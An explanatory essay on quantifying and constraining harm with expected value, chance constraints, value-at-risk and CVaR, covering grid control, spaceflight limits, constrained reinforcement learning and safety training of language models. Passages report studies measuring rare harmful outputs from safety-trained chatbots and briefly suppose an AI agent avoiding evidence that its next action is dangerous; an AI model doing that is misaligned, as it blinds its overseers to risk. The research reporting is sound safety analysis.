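Expected harm is elicitable because the mean is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. Squared error also works for the probability of a violation if each year counts as 1 when there is a violation and 0 otherwise. For value-at-risk, the regulator can penalize a company that forecasts $b$ by the cost of holding a reserve in the CVaR formula, $b+\max(L-b,0)/\alpha$. The expected penalty is lowest when $b$ is the value-at-risk.

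CVaR on its own isn't elicitable, as Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011. An example with the worst 5% of outcomes explains why. System A loses 2 half the time, so its CVaR is 2. Another system that loses 10 with probability 1% also has a CVaR of 2. If a coin toss decides which system runs, there is a 0.5% chance of losing 10 and a 25% chance of losing 2, so the CVaR is

$$\frac{0.005\times10+0.045\times2}{0.05}=2.8.$$

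No scoring rule can always give the correct CVaR the best expected score. If one did, 2 would be the best forecast for each system. With the coin toss, the expected score of any forecast is the average of its expected scores for the two systems, so 2 would still be the best forecast, even though the correct CVaR is then 2.8.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015) get around this in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* by proving that value-at-risk and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. A regulator can then compare only joint forecasts of the two, so each company has to report both numbers (*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, 2017).

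This problem concerns ranking forecasts. A regulator can still check one company's CVaR forecast by comparing it with the average loss on the company's worst days, but the worst 2.5% of a year of 250 trading days is only about six days.

Bank regulators use both value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, now base capital on CVaR but also require each trading desk to pass a quarterly *backtest*, which compares its past forecasts with its results. According to *Intelligent FRTB Backtesting for Optimal Basel III Validation Compliance*, a guide by the consultancy Advisori, the desk's backtest uses value-at-risk and counts the days when losses exceed the forecast. At the 1% level, a correct model averages 2.5 such days in a year of 250 trading days and has about an 11% chance of five or more.

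CVaR estimates are also sensitive to individual observations. Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo showed in 2010 that estimates of value-at-risk from past data are robust to small changes in the data, under mild conditions, but estimates of CVaR aren't. Suppose the regulator has 10,000 observations and corrects the largest from 100 to 10,000. The estimated CVaR, taken as the average of the worst 1%, rises by 99, while the estimated value-at-risk stays the same. That stability is useful if the correction is a mistake, but if the correction is right, the estimated value-at-risk doesn't reflect what may be the most important fact in the data.

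### Checking a model instead of sampling it

A *model checker* is a program that calculates what a mathematical model of a system can do by analysing its states, so its results don't depend on a random sample. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on Storm, a widely applicable model checker that has been in development for a decade. Storm works on Markov decision processes, the models of states, actions and costs described earlier, and can find the lowest risk that any policy could achieve.

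How hard this is depends on whether a run ends with a single amount of harm or accumulates harm step by step. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) studies the first case. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2023) summarizes the known results for the second. In the table, harm is assumed to be never negative.

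| Quantity | One amount of harm at the end | Harm accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | Polynomial time | PSPACE-hard; exponential-time algorithms |
| Expected harm | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| CVaR | Polynomial time | Exponential-time algorithms |

A *PSPACE-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

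Expected harm stays easy because past harm adds the same amount to the total whatever the AI does next, so it doesn't affect the best next action. Under a chance constraint, past harm can change the best next action. If the grid has already lost 49,000 customer-hours this year and the threshold is 50,000, the AI may need to be far more careful than it was in January. A model checker therefore has to consider every combination of state and running total. If the total is counted in whole customer-hours, a threshold of 50,000 multiplies the number of states by about 50,000, which may be manageable. The multiplier grows tenfold with every extra digit in the threshold, which is why the general problem takes exponential time.

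Meggendorfer's *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) shows that optimizing CVaR becomes simpler once a run's accumulated cost has passed the value-at-risk. The run is then certain to be among the worst outcomes, so the best policy minimizes the expected remaining cost. Before that point, the policy may need an exponential amount of memory, but Meggendorfer's prototype still gave exact answers for several models of moderate size.

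Checking caps on several kinds of harm is also harder with CVaR than with expected value. If each run ends with several amounts, such as lost power and damaged equipment, a model checker can handle a separate cap on the expected value of each in polynomial time. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that the problem is NP-hard with CVaR caps. Randomizing can raise CVaR, as in the coin toss above, where mixing two systems with a CVaR of 2 gave 2.8. A CVaR cap can therefore force a policy to choose one action outright, and enough forced choices can encode a hard logic puzzle.

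The regulator can also get the maximum harm from a model with a finite number of outcomes, which it couldn't get from trials. That maximum is too low if the engineers left the worst blackout out of the model.

### Rare failures of language models

Nobody can list every state of a large language model, so researchers use samples to estimate how often rare failures occur. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query would happen about once a day in a service that answers a million queries a day, but a test of a few thousand queries would probably miss it.

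*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions. With one answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of answers per question also changed which of two models looked safer.

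To avoid such large samples, they drew answers from altered models that misbehave more often and corrected the results for the alteration. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Ordinary sampling can't confirm the smallest estimates, because 10,000 harmless answers show only that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000.

A low estimate for one question is weak evidence that similar questions are also low-risk. When Angell and colleagues reworded each question 25 times without trying to trick the models, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in a million to 19%. They could still use results from 30% of the reworded questions to predict the highest probabilities among the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model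 Behaviors*, similarly forecast risks for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Both methods need test questions that resemble the ones people will ask.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but in very small models and for a simpler event, the model choosing a particular word or symbol. They compared estimation methods using a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. Their new method often did best when the rule penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally. When the rule penalized underestimates much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A regulator worried about underestimating the risk of a disaster might reasonably prefer the older method.

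These studies all estimate the probability of an event, which is what a chance constraint needs. Angell and colleagues' automated judge graded answers to the harmful questions from 0 to 1, but they counted every answer graded 0.75 or higher simply as harmful. Because the grades have a maximum, researchers could use the same samples to estimate the average of the worst 1% of grades. Limiting that average would not necessarily limit the actual harm, because an answer that helps someone commit a small fraud could get the same grade as one that helps cause thousands of deaths.

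To certify a tail average for real harm, a regulator would need a scale that separates such cases and has a defensible maximum. This seems feasible for an AI agent that can spend at most £10,000 or control one substation, provided engineers can prove the agent can't get around the restriction. For a general-purpose model with millions of users, it is hard to name a maximum short of a global catastrophe, and a limit based on that would be too loose to be useful.

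Researchers could test the methods on simulated systems whose true tail averages they know. They would give the certifiers only samples and the claimed maximum harm, then count how often the certified limit was below the true average and how often it was too high to pass a safe system. If the methods did well across many kinds of tails, including power laws with an index below 2, the remaining dispute would be about the claimed maximum. If the methods did badly, regulators would do better to limit the probability of harm at several levels of severity and separately restrict how much harm a system can cause.

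## Changing plans and learning new information

A regulator certifies a grid controller before it runs, but forecasts and equipment readings keep arriving afterwards. Someone has to decide whether the safety requirement applies once, to the whole plan, or again to each decision as new information comes in. If the company pays a price for expected harm, this choice doesn't affect what the company does. Under a chance constraint or a limit on CVaR, the choice can change which plans pass, and can even mean that receiving a free forecast leaves the company worse off.

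### A forecast that raises costs

Suppose the company buys reserve power each day at a price of 1 per unit, and the residents accept a 10% chance of a shortage. On 5% of days demand is high and the grid needs a reserve of 10 units. On all other days 2 units are enough. Without a forecast, the company can buy 2 units every day, which costs 2 per day and leaves a 5% chance of a shortage.

Now suppose the company gets a perfect forecast for free, and the residents apply the 10% limit after each forecast. On a high-demand day, a reserve of 2 would make a shortage certain, so the company has to buy 10. Its average cost rises to

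$$0.05\times10+0.95\times2=2.4.$$

An imperfect forecast can do the same. If it identifies half of the high-demand days and never gives a false alarm, the company buys 10 on 2.5% of days and its average cost is 2.2. R. A. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) contains an example with this pattern, in which partial and perfect information both have negative value and perfect information is worse.

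This can't happen to someone who maximizes expected value. The textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* explains that the worst such a person can do with information is ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) studies a cautious rule that assumes the least favourable of several probability estimates. It proves that free information can have negative value under this rule if the decision-maker has to act on it. Applying the 10% limit after each forecast has a similar effect, because the company can no longer buy 2 regardless of the forecast.

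The extra 0.4 prevents every shortage. The company spends 8 more on each high-demand day than before, which is worthwhile if a shortage does more than 8 worth of damage. The forecast looks harmful only because being safer than the limit has no value under a chance constraint. If the company instead paid 100 for each shortage, its average total cost would be 7 without a forecast (2 for the reserve and 5 for shortages) and 2.4 with a perfect one, so the forecast would be worth 4.6 a day.

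### The argument over Blau's example

Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma* (1975), complaining that Blau had only sketched his wider objections to the method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson criticized the method more harshly in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared it with models that include the cost of correcting a bad outcome later, such as the cost of buying emergency power during a shortage. They found little evidence that people used chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

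In 1985, Jagannathan offered a Bayesian treatment of the problem in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*. LaValle objected in a 1987 response that Jagannathan had changed the problem by introducing a utility function. Information can't have negative value in the new problem, but this doesn't refute Blau. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

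The best reply to Blau is probably that the residents should apply the limit once, in advance, to the company's whole plan for responding to forecasts. Buying 2 every day then still meets the limit, so a forecast can't raise the company's costs.

But the residents may not like how the company uses the forecast. A reserve of 2 is useless on a high-demand day, so the company can save money by buying nothing on those days. Those days use up only half of the permitted 10%, so it can also buy nothing on another 5% of days. Its average cost falls to 1.8, while the frequency of shortages doubles from 5% to 10%. The forecast lets the company identify the most expensive cases and, like Basak and Shapiro's investor, leave them unprotected.

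### Limits that last for a whole mission

*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) studies controllers that must stay safe for an entire mission with at least a given probability. A plan that meets this requirement at the start may later, through bad luck alone, reach a state from which the chance of finishing safely is below the limit. The remaining chance equals the original one when averaged over everything that might happen, counting missions that have already failed as zero. For example, buying a reserve of 2 is 95% safe before the forecast, but afterwards it is either completely safe or certain to fail.

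If the controller had to meet the original probability again at every step, it might therefore have no acceptable plan. Wang and Gros instead let the controller switch to a new plan if that plan's probability of staying safe is at least a specified fraction of the old plan's current probability. The old plan always meets this condition, so the controller always has an allowed plan. Multiplying the fractions together gives a guarantee for the whole mission. If the first plan is 99.5% safe and the requirement is 99%, the revisions can together give up about half a percentage point.

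This method also doesn't fix a problem with limits that cover a whole period. If a blackout in January exceeds the residents' threshold for the year, the year already counts as a violation, so the chance constraint gives the company no reason to prevent a second blackout in February. A price on expected harm would still apply in February at the same rate.

### How CVaR reverses a choice

Suppose next week's weather will be either stormy or calm, with equal probability. The company has two plans. In each kind of weather, plan X leads to one of two possible losses with equal probability, while plan Y leads to a single certain loss.

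| | Plan X | Plan Y | Lower average of the worst half | Lower expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy week | 10 or 0 | 9 | Y (9 against 10) | X (5 against 9) |
| Calm week | 4 or 0 | 3 | Y (3 against 4) | X (2 against 3) |
| In advance | 10, 4, 0 or 0 | 9 or 3 | X (7 against 9) | X (3.5 against 6) |

Before the weather is known, the worst half of X's outcomes consists of losses of 10 and 4, which average 7. The worst half of Y's is the loss of 9. A company that minimizes the average of the worst half therefore chooses X. But once the company knows the weather, the same calculation leads it to choose Y, whatever the weather is. In a stormy week, for example, the loss of 4 is no longer possible, so it no longer lowers the average of X's worst half.

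If the company can switch after learning the weather, it always ends up with Y, which scores 9 by the standard it used in advance. Learning the weather makes it worse off by 2, much as the forecast did in Blau's problem.

Expected harm doesn't reverse because the overall average is an average of the averages for each kind of weather:

$$E[L]=\tfrac12E[L\mid\text{stormy}]+\tfrac12E[L\mid\text{calm}].$$

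If one plan has less expected harm than another in both kinds of weather, it also has less expected harm before the weather is known. Similarly, if its worst possible loss is lower in both kinds of weather, its worst possible loss can't be higher beforehand. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, point out that CVaR becomes consistent at its two extremes, where it equals the average or the worst case.

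This defence works when expected harm is penalised at a fixed rate, but not when it is capped. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example by Moshe Haviv in which a system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half, the system ends up in a place where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the operator does. Otherwise, the operator chooses between earning $20 a step with 10% of the time in bad states and earning $10 a step with less time in them. Judged in advance, the $20 option breaks the cap, because the average of 20% and 10% is 15%. Once the operator knows that the system has avoided the 20% outcome, the $20 option appears to meet the cap, because 10% is below 12.5%.

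Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal if the cap tightens to 5% at that point, because the bad place accounts for the difference between the two caps. They suspect that this wouldn't satisfy Haviv, since the operator would give up $10 a step because of something that can no longer happen.

### Three repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to commit to the first plan. The company chooses X and keeps to it in a stormy week, even though the worst half of X's outcomes that week averages 10 and Y would guarantee 9. This preserves the score calculated in advance, but someone needs the power to enforce the plan, and residents in the middle of a storm may see little reason to honour it.

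A second repair is to *nest* the measure. The company first calculates the average of the worst half for each kind of weather, and then takes the worst half of those results. X scores 10 and 4, so its nested score is 10. Y scores 9 and 3, so its nested score is 9. The company now prefers Y both before and after it learns the weather, but Y's expected harm is 6, compared with 3.5 for X.

Nesting becomes more cautious with every stage. If each step towards a disaster has a probability of at least 5%, a nested worst-5% average treats the disaster as certain, even though ten such steps in a row could have a combined probability of only one in ten trillion. In an example by Gagne and Dayan, an agent using a nested worst-10% average accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5, and gives up a 90% chance of gaining 2. Chapman and colleagues add that nested measures can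 be hard to interpret, because the result is no longer the average of a stated share of outcomes.

Nesting doesn't guarantee consistency. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) shows that a plan can be optimal under nested CVaR and still do needlessly badly in a mild branch. The nested score may depend only on the worse branch, in which case careful and careless plans for the mild branch score the same.

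Gagne and Dayan compared commitment, nesting and simple recalculation in a simulated grid above a lava pit. An agent earned 3 for leaving on the right, lost 2 for leaving on the left and lost 15 for falling in. Moving right carried twice the risk of slipping towards the lava. All three versions used the worst 18% of outcomes. The committed agent headed right from every square, even those next to the lava. The agent that recalculated at each step set out to the right but turned back if it slipped. The nested agent gave up at the start.

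The third repair is to carry a record of past harm or remaining risk along with the state of the system. For CVaR, the reserve formula provides one. The company fixes a reserve in advance, and in each kind of weather it picks the plan with the smaller expected loss beyond that reserve. With a reserve of 3, that means X in a stormy week (3.5 against 6) and Y in a calm one (0 against 0.5). This combined plan has a worst-half average of

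$$3+2\left(\tfrac12\times3.5+\tfrac12\times0\right)=6.5,$$

which is better than either X or Y alone and is the best the company can do. The company has no reason to change its mind as long as it keeps using the same reserve. Over many steps it also has to track the harm so far, which multiplies the number of states, as in model checking. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) applies a similar idea to constraints, by tracking the remaining risk allowance, and uses it to resolve Haviv's example.

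### A popular shortcut that fails

Many researchers track a share of outcomes, between 0 and 1, rather than an amount of harm, which may have no upper limit. Their method uses the adversary who can change the probabilities in the world model. For the worst half of outcomes, the adversary can at most double any probability. The adversary first shifts probability between stormy and calm weather, then between the outcomes within each. The method finds the company's best plan for every possible shift, then looks for the shift that does the most harm.

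The method lets the company adapt its plan to the adversary's shift, but the company actually has to fix its plan before the adversary moves. For the plans above, the method therefore gives an average of about 6.33, although no plan does better than 6.5.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, discovered this error, and their finding contradicted optimality claims in several published papers. In their example, the method calculates an average reward of 4 over the worst half of outcomes, but the best plan achieves 0. Dividing the shares more finely doesn't fix the error. A similar method for value-at-risk is correct, and so are methods that track the accumulated reward.

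In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) give a case where no single policy, even one that adapts to the current share, is optimal for every share a user might start with. Researchers had hoped such a policy was possible. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each target share. The residents and the company would then need to agree on the share before training, and couldn't simply adjust it afterwards.

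### One limit for the deployment or one for each decision

The US Federal Aviation Administration had to settle this question for commercial spaceflight. In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), it gave launches to orbit and reentries from orbit separate limits of 0.0001 expected casualties each. It reasoned that they are separate events, and that a combined limit would make the reentry calculation depend needlessly on the chance of a failed launch.

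Suborbital flights kept a single limit. The company Sierra Nevada wanted one for each phase, because each involves its own operational decisions. XCOR, another company, replied that a suborbital vehicle comes down within minutes whatever anyone decides, and the FAA agreed. The FAA later allowed SpaceX's near-orbital Starship flights, which count as suborbital, a total of 0.0002, provided that neither phase exceeds 0.0001.

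Expected casualties add up, so two limits of 0.0001 clearly permit 0.0002 in total. Splitting up a chance constraint or a CVaR limit has less obvious effects, and can give the company a reason to avoid information. If a 10% limit applies after every forecast, the company in the first example would rather not have the forecast. An AI agent under a limit on each action, like the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, might also gain by avoiding evidence that its next action is dangerous. A regulator who chooses limits of this kind should also specify what information the system must collect.

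A single limit for the whole deployment removes that incentive but lets the company choose which days to leave unprotected. The residents could combine the two, as the FAA did for Starship, by setting an annual limit and a looser one that applies after each forecast. The company would still have to buy the full reserve when it knew a shortage was coming. Its average costs might rise, but the residents could reasonably answer that a good record on other days doesn't excuse a shortage it saw coming and could have prevented.

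## Training AI agents under each requirement

Engineers can train a grid controller by *reinforcement learning* instead of working out its behaviour directly. The AI tries actions in a simulation, receiving rewards for good results and penalties for harm, and an algorithm makes the more successful actions more likely. The safety requirement has to guide this learning, and some requirements give the algorithm much more to learn from than others.

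Researchers who train agents under a safety requirement usually cap the expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues list 22 representative publications that use this cap and only four that limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

### How each limit enters the training

To enforce a cap on expected cost, the algorithm learns a price. It subtracts the price times the cost from the reward, trains the AI for a while, and then adjusts the price. The update that Kushwaha and colleagues describe is, in words,

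$$\text{new price}=\text{old price}+\text{step size}\times(\text{average cost}-\text{cap}),$$

with the price never allowed to fall below zero.

In the earlier example of calm and strained days, the residents capped harm at 100 customer-hours a day, which implied a price of £5 per customer-hour. Suppose training starts at a price of zero, with a step size of 1p. At first the AI always runs lean and causes 200 customer-hours of harm a day, so the price rises by £1 each round. Once the price passes £5, the AI switches to always buying reserve power, harm drops to zero and the price starts to fall. From then on the price keeps crossing £5 and the AI keeps switching, so it meets the cap only on average over many rounds. Real algorithms change behaviour more gradually, which makes the swings smaller. But *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that such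 methods put no bound on violations during training.

The same method can enforce a chance constraint through the 0-or-1 cost described earlier, whose average is the probability of a violation. However, a near miss and a harmless year both have a cost of 0, so the algorithm learns nothing from near misses. If 1% of 1,000 simulated years contain a violation, the algorithm has only about ten examples to learn from, and the standard error of its probability estimate is almost a third of the estimate. As the AI becomes safer, the same number of simulated years contains fewer violations to learn from.

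For CVaR, the algorithm learns the cut-off in the reserve formula along with the AI's behaviour, and averages the harm beyond it. The severity of harm now affects training, but if CVaR covers the worst 1% of 1,000 years, only about ten years contribute to the average. Tangri and Calliess show that, under some technical conditions, halving this percentage doubles the number of simulated runs needed for the same relative accuracy.

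None of this helps much with system B, which causes a blackout in about five of 1,000 simulated years. When harm is this rare, the worst-5% average is 20 times expected harm, so training on either measure relies on the same five years.

### Bounding violations with a mean and a variance

Tangri and Calliess's own method, Canary, estimates only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total harm in a run. Every run with some harm in it contributes to these estimates. Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability of a violation. If $\mu$ is below the threshold $t$,

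$$P(L\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(t-\mu)^2}.$$

This is a one-sided version of the Chebyshev bound that Roy's investor used. For Roy's first portfolio, it lowers the bound on the probability of ruin from 11% to 10%. No tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone.

If the right side must be at most $\varepsilon$, rearranging gives

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon-1}\;\le\;t.$$

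At a 5% tolerance, the threshold must be at least 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.645 if harm were normally distributed. At 2%, the figures are 7 and 2.05.

Standard algorithms need a cost that adds up step by step, and a variance doesn't. Canary gets around this by tracking the harm so far. If that is $y$ and the next step adds $c$, the squared total rises by

$$(y+c)^2-y^2=c^2+2yc,$$

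which the algorithm can treat as the cost of that step. Canary also changes the AI's behaviour only slightly in each update. If no small change meets the requirement, it first brings the mean below the threshold and then reduces the bound.

Replacing the probability with this bound changes what the AI learns to avoid. The numbers below are for the three grid systems with a threshold of 5.

| | System A | System B | System C |
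|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of a violation | 0 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Cantelli bound | 5.9% | 71% | 7.8% |

B is safer than C under the chance constraint but far more dangerous under the bound, because the bound uses the variance, which depends on the squares of the losses. Residents who fear B's blackout may welcome this, but those who chose a chance constraint to avoid comparing the severity of blackouts now have a rule that depends on severity.

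### What the experiments found

Tangri and Calliess tested five methods on three simulated tasks, training each method 30 times per task:

- In EcoAnt, a walking robot has to move forward quickly on a limited battery.
- In PointGoal, an agent heads for a target while avoiding hazardous areas.
- In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid, and each visit to an icy tile costs 1.

In each task, the total cost was allowed to exceed a set limit in at most 2% of runs. The table gives the measured probability of a violation over the second half of training, followed by the average reward.

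| Method | What it limits | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 69.4%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 1.00 |
| CPO | Average of a 0-or-1 cost | 3.0%; 203 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 0.96 |
| CPPO | CVaR, with a learned price | 4.8%; 48 | 4.5%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR, with small updates | 3.8%; 123 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 0.93 |
| Canary | Cantelli bound | 0.2%; 81 | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

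Canary was the only method whose average stayed below 2% in every task. It met the limit in all 30 runs on EcoAnt and in 87% of runs on each of the other tasks. CVaR-CPO matched it on PointGoal but met the limit in only 53% of runs on IcyLake and in none on EcoAnt.

Any system that meets a CVaR limit also meets the matching chance constraint. The CVaR agents broke the chance constraint because training never got them to meet the CVaR limit. Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain CPPO's failure on IcyLake, since all 12 settings that Tangri and Calliess tried gave violation rates between 32% and 37%.

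Canary traded reward for reliability. On EcoAnt, its violation rate was a tenth of the 2% limit, but it earned only 40% of CPO's reward. CPO exceeded the limit by one percentage point, and a designer might get it under 2% by training it with a tolerance of 1%. The comparison doesn't show whether this would work, because every method had the same 2% target. A fairer test would vary the tolerance for each method and compare violation rates at equal reward.

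The EcoAnt results also show how unreliable it can be to assume a normal distribution. At the end of training, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a violation would be around one in a billion, about two million times too low. Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 2.6%, 13 times too high. That bound is also above 2%, so the agents met the chance constraint without ever meeting the stricter condition that Canary was meant to enforce.

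Canary's advantage depends on harm being common. The EcoAnt robot uses energy at every step, so every run adds to the estimates. With system B, only about five years in 1,000 would contain a blackout. If a batch of simulated years contained none, Canary would estimate both the mean and the variance at zero, and the bound would make B look perfectly safe.

These experiments don't test a cap on expected harm. CPO normally enforces one, but here Tangri and Calliess gave it the 0-or-1 cost.

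### A problem where the rule made little difference

Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) ask in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* when to take a single measurement so that the next decision is safe and cheap. In one problem, health officials count infections on one day and then set quarantine rates. In another, doctors take one blood sample and then choose a drug dose.

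Go and colleagues define three versions of the safety requirement. The average-based version only requires the decision to be safe if every unknown quantity equals its estimated average, which is weaker than a cap on expected harm. They report results for the other two, a chance constraint and a CVaR limit, which gave similar results. For the drug, both led to a sample at hour 22, while a standard method that only maximizes information led to one at hour 17. For the epidemic, the best time was around days 7 to 11 under both, compared with day 5 under the standard method.

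The two rules weren't quite equally strict in the drug problem, where the chance constraint had a 20% tolerance and the CVaR limit covered the worst 30% of outcomes. Still, designing the measurement around the decision seems to have mattered more here than the choice of rule.

CVaR wasn't faster to compute. One evaluation of the drug problem took about 5 seconds with the chance constraint and 16 with CVaR, and the epidemic problem took over six minutes with either. Go and colleagues avoided the hard search for which scenarios to allow to fail by dropping the least likely ones in advance and requiring safety in all the rest. That keeps the problem convex, but a different choice of scenarios might give a better objective value.

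### Language models and the cap on average cost

Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score well. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. A reward model learns from the first kind and a *cost model* from the second, and training solves

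$$\max_\theta\;E[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[c(x,y)]\le d.$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the middle term keeps the chatbot close to its original version. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Safe RLHF adjusts the weight it puts on cost during training, much as in the grid example.

Unlike customer-hours, these costs can be negative, and a response counts as harmful only if its cost is above zero. Very safe responses can therefore offset harmful ones in the average. If 90% of responses score −12 and 10% score 8, the average is −10, and the chatbot meets a cap of −10 even though one response in ten is harmful.

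*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probability to the requirement. This is the confidence, given limited data, that the true average cost is below the cap, and it doesn't limit the share of harmful responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR as a goal instead of a limit, following a 2024 method that maximizes the average reward over the worst share of responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and weighs reward against cost as the model writes its response.

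### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared Safe RLHF with rules based on more than the average cost. Its method, RAD, takes responses from the chatbot and from a reference model, sorts each set by cost, and compares responses of the same rank, such as the worst with the worst. It multiplies the improvement at each rank by a weight and requires the total to reach a set level. Equal weights correspond to average cost, weight on only the worst share to CVaR, and weight on a single rank to value-at-risk.

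If the chatbot is better at every rank, its costs are lower in the sense of *stochastic dominance*, and none of the three measures can rate it worse than the reference model. RAD doesn't quite require this, because it counts only the ranks that improve, so a large improvement at some ranks could hide worse results at others. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantees hold fully only when no rank gets worse, which they say is typical near the end of training.

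They trained a three-billion-parameter model with three runs per rule, using the same reward and cost models throughout. They then tested the trained models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini judging which of two responses was less harmful.

| Training | Harmless responses, according to the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
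|---|---|---|---|
| None of the safety rules | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, value-at-risk | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The CVaR version cut the share of harmful responses from 7% to 3%, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. Safe RLHF produced the safer chatbot by expected cost, while RAD produced the safer one by CVaR or the share of harmful responses. The safety ranking of these two real models depends on the measure, as it did for the three grid systems.

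The improvement came with a loss of helpfulness, since the reward model rated the CVaR version's responses below Safe RLHF's. The version with exponential weights, which count every rank but emphasize the worst, was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues describe their models as consistently safer, but two of the seven versions averaged below Safe RLHF's 93%, with large differences between training runs.

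The 97% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same cost model was used to train the chatbots and to score them. With the independent judge, the CVaR version's lead over Safe RLHF was smaller than the variation between runs.

### A chance constraint that turns into an average

Fine-tuning a chatbot for a new task can weaken its safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, try to prevent this with a chance constraint. They take 5,000 examples of safe responses and measure how far each response's log-probability falls during fine-tuning. A fall of 0.1 means that the chatbot has become about 10% less likely to give that response. The constraint allows a larger fall for at most 5% of the examples.

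A 0-or-1 count doesn't tell the algorithm which way to adjust the model, so they replace it with a hinge like the one that leads from a chance constraint to CVaR. With the settings in their main experiments, the requirement on $n$ examples is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(1+10(\Delta_i-0.1),\,0\big)\le0.05.$$

But $1+10(\Delta_i-0.1)$ is just $10\Delta_i$, so this is the same as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\Delta_i,0)\le0.005.$$

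This is a cap on expected harm, if harm is the drop in the probability of a safe response. It implies the chance constraint, because if that probability fell by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of examples, the average harm would exceed 0.005. Unlike a limit on the ordinary average change, it doesn't let improvements on some examples offset drops on others.

Their algorithm takes the normal training step unless that would move the model too quickly towards breaking the requirement, in which case it makes the smallest correction that avoids this. It doesn't learn a penalty weight. They fine-tuned three models with up to nine billion parameters on sentiment, news and mathematics tasks, after replacing half of the training data with harmful examples. They report that their method consistently outperformed existing defences.

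Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that safety should be defined by reliability instead of average risk. Their results don't seem to support that conclusion, because the one-sided average and the new algorithm could easily explain them. Safe RLHF could easily use the one-sided average too. In the example above, where one response in ten is harmful, counting every negative cost as zero would raise the average cost from −10 to 0.8.

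### What the benchmarks leave out

The scores in the language-model experiments don't measure the size of harm. The cost model learns from comparisons, so the difference between two scores represents how likely people are to call one response more harmful than the other. A difference of 10 means that they would almost always agree, whether the worse response would cost someone £50 or kill a thousand people. For now, the share of responses scoring above zero is probably easier to interpret than expected cost or CVaR, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

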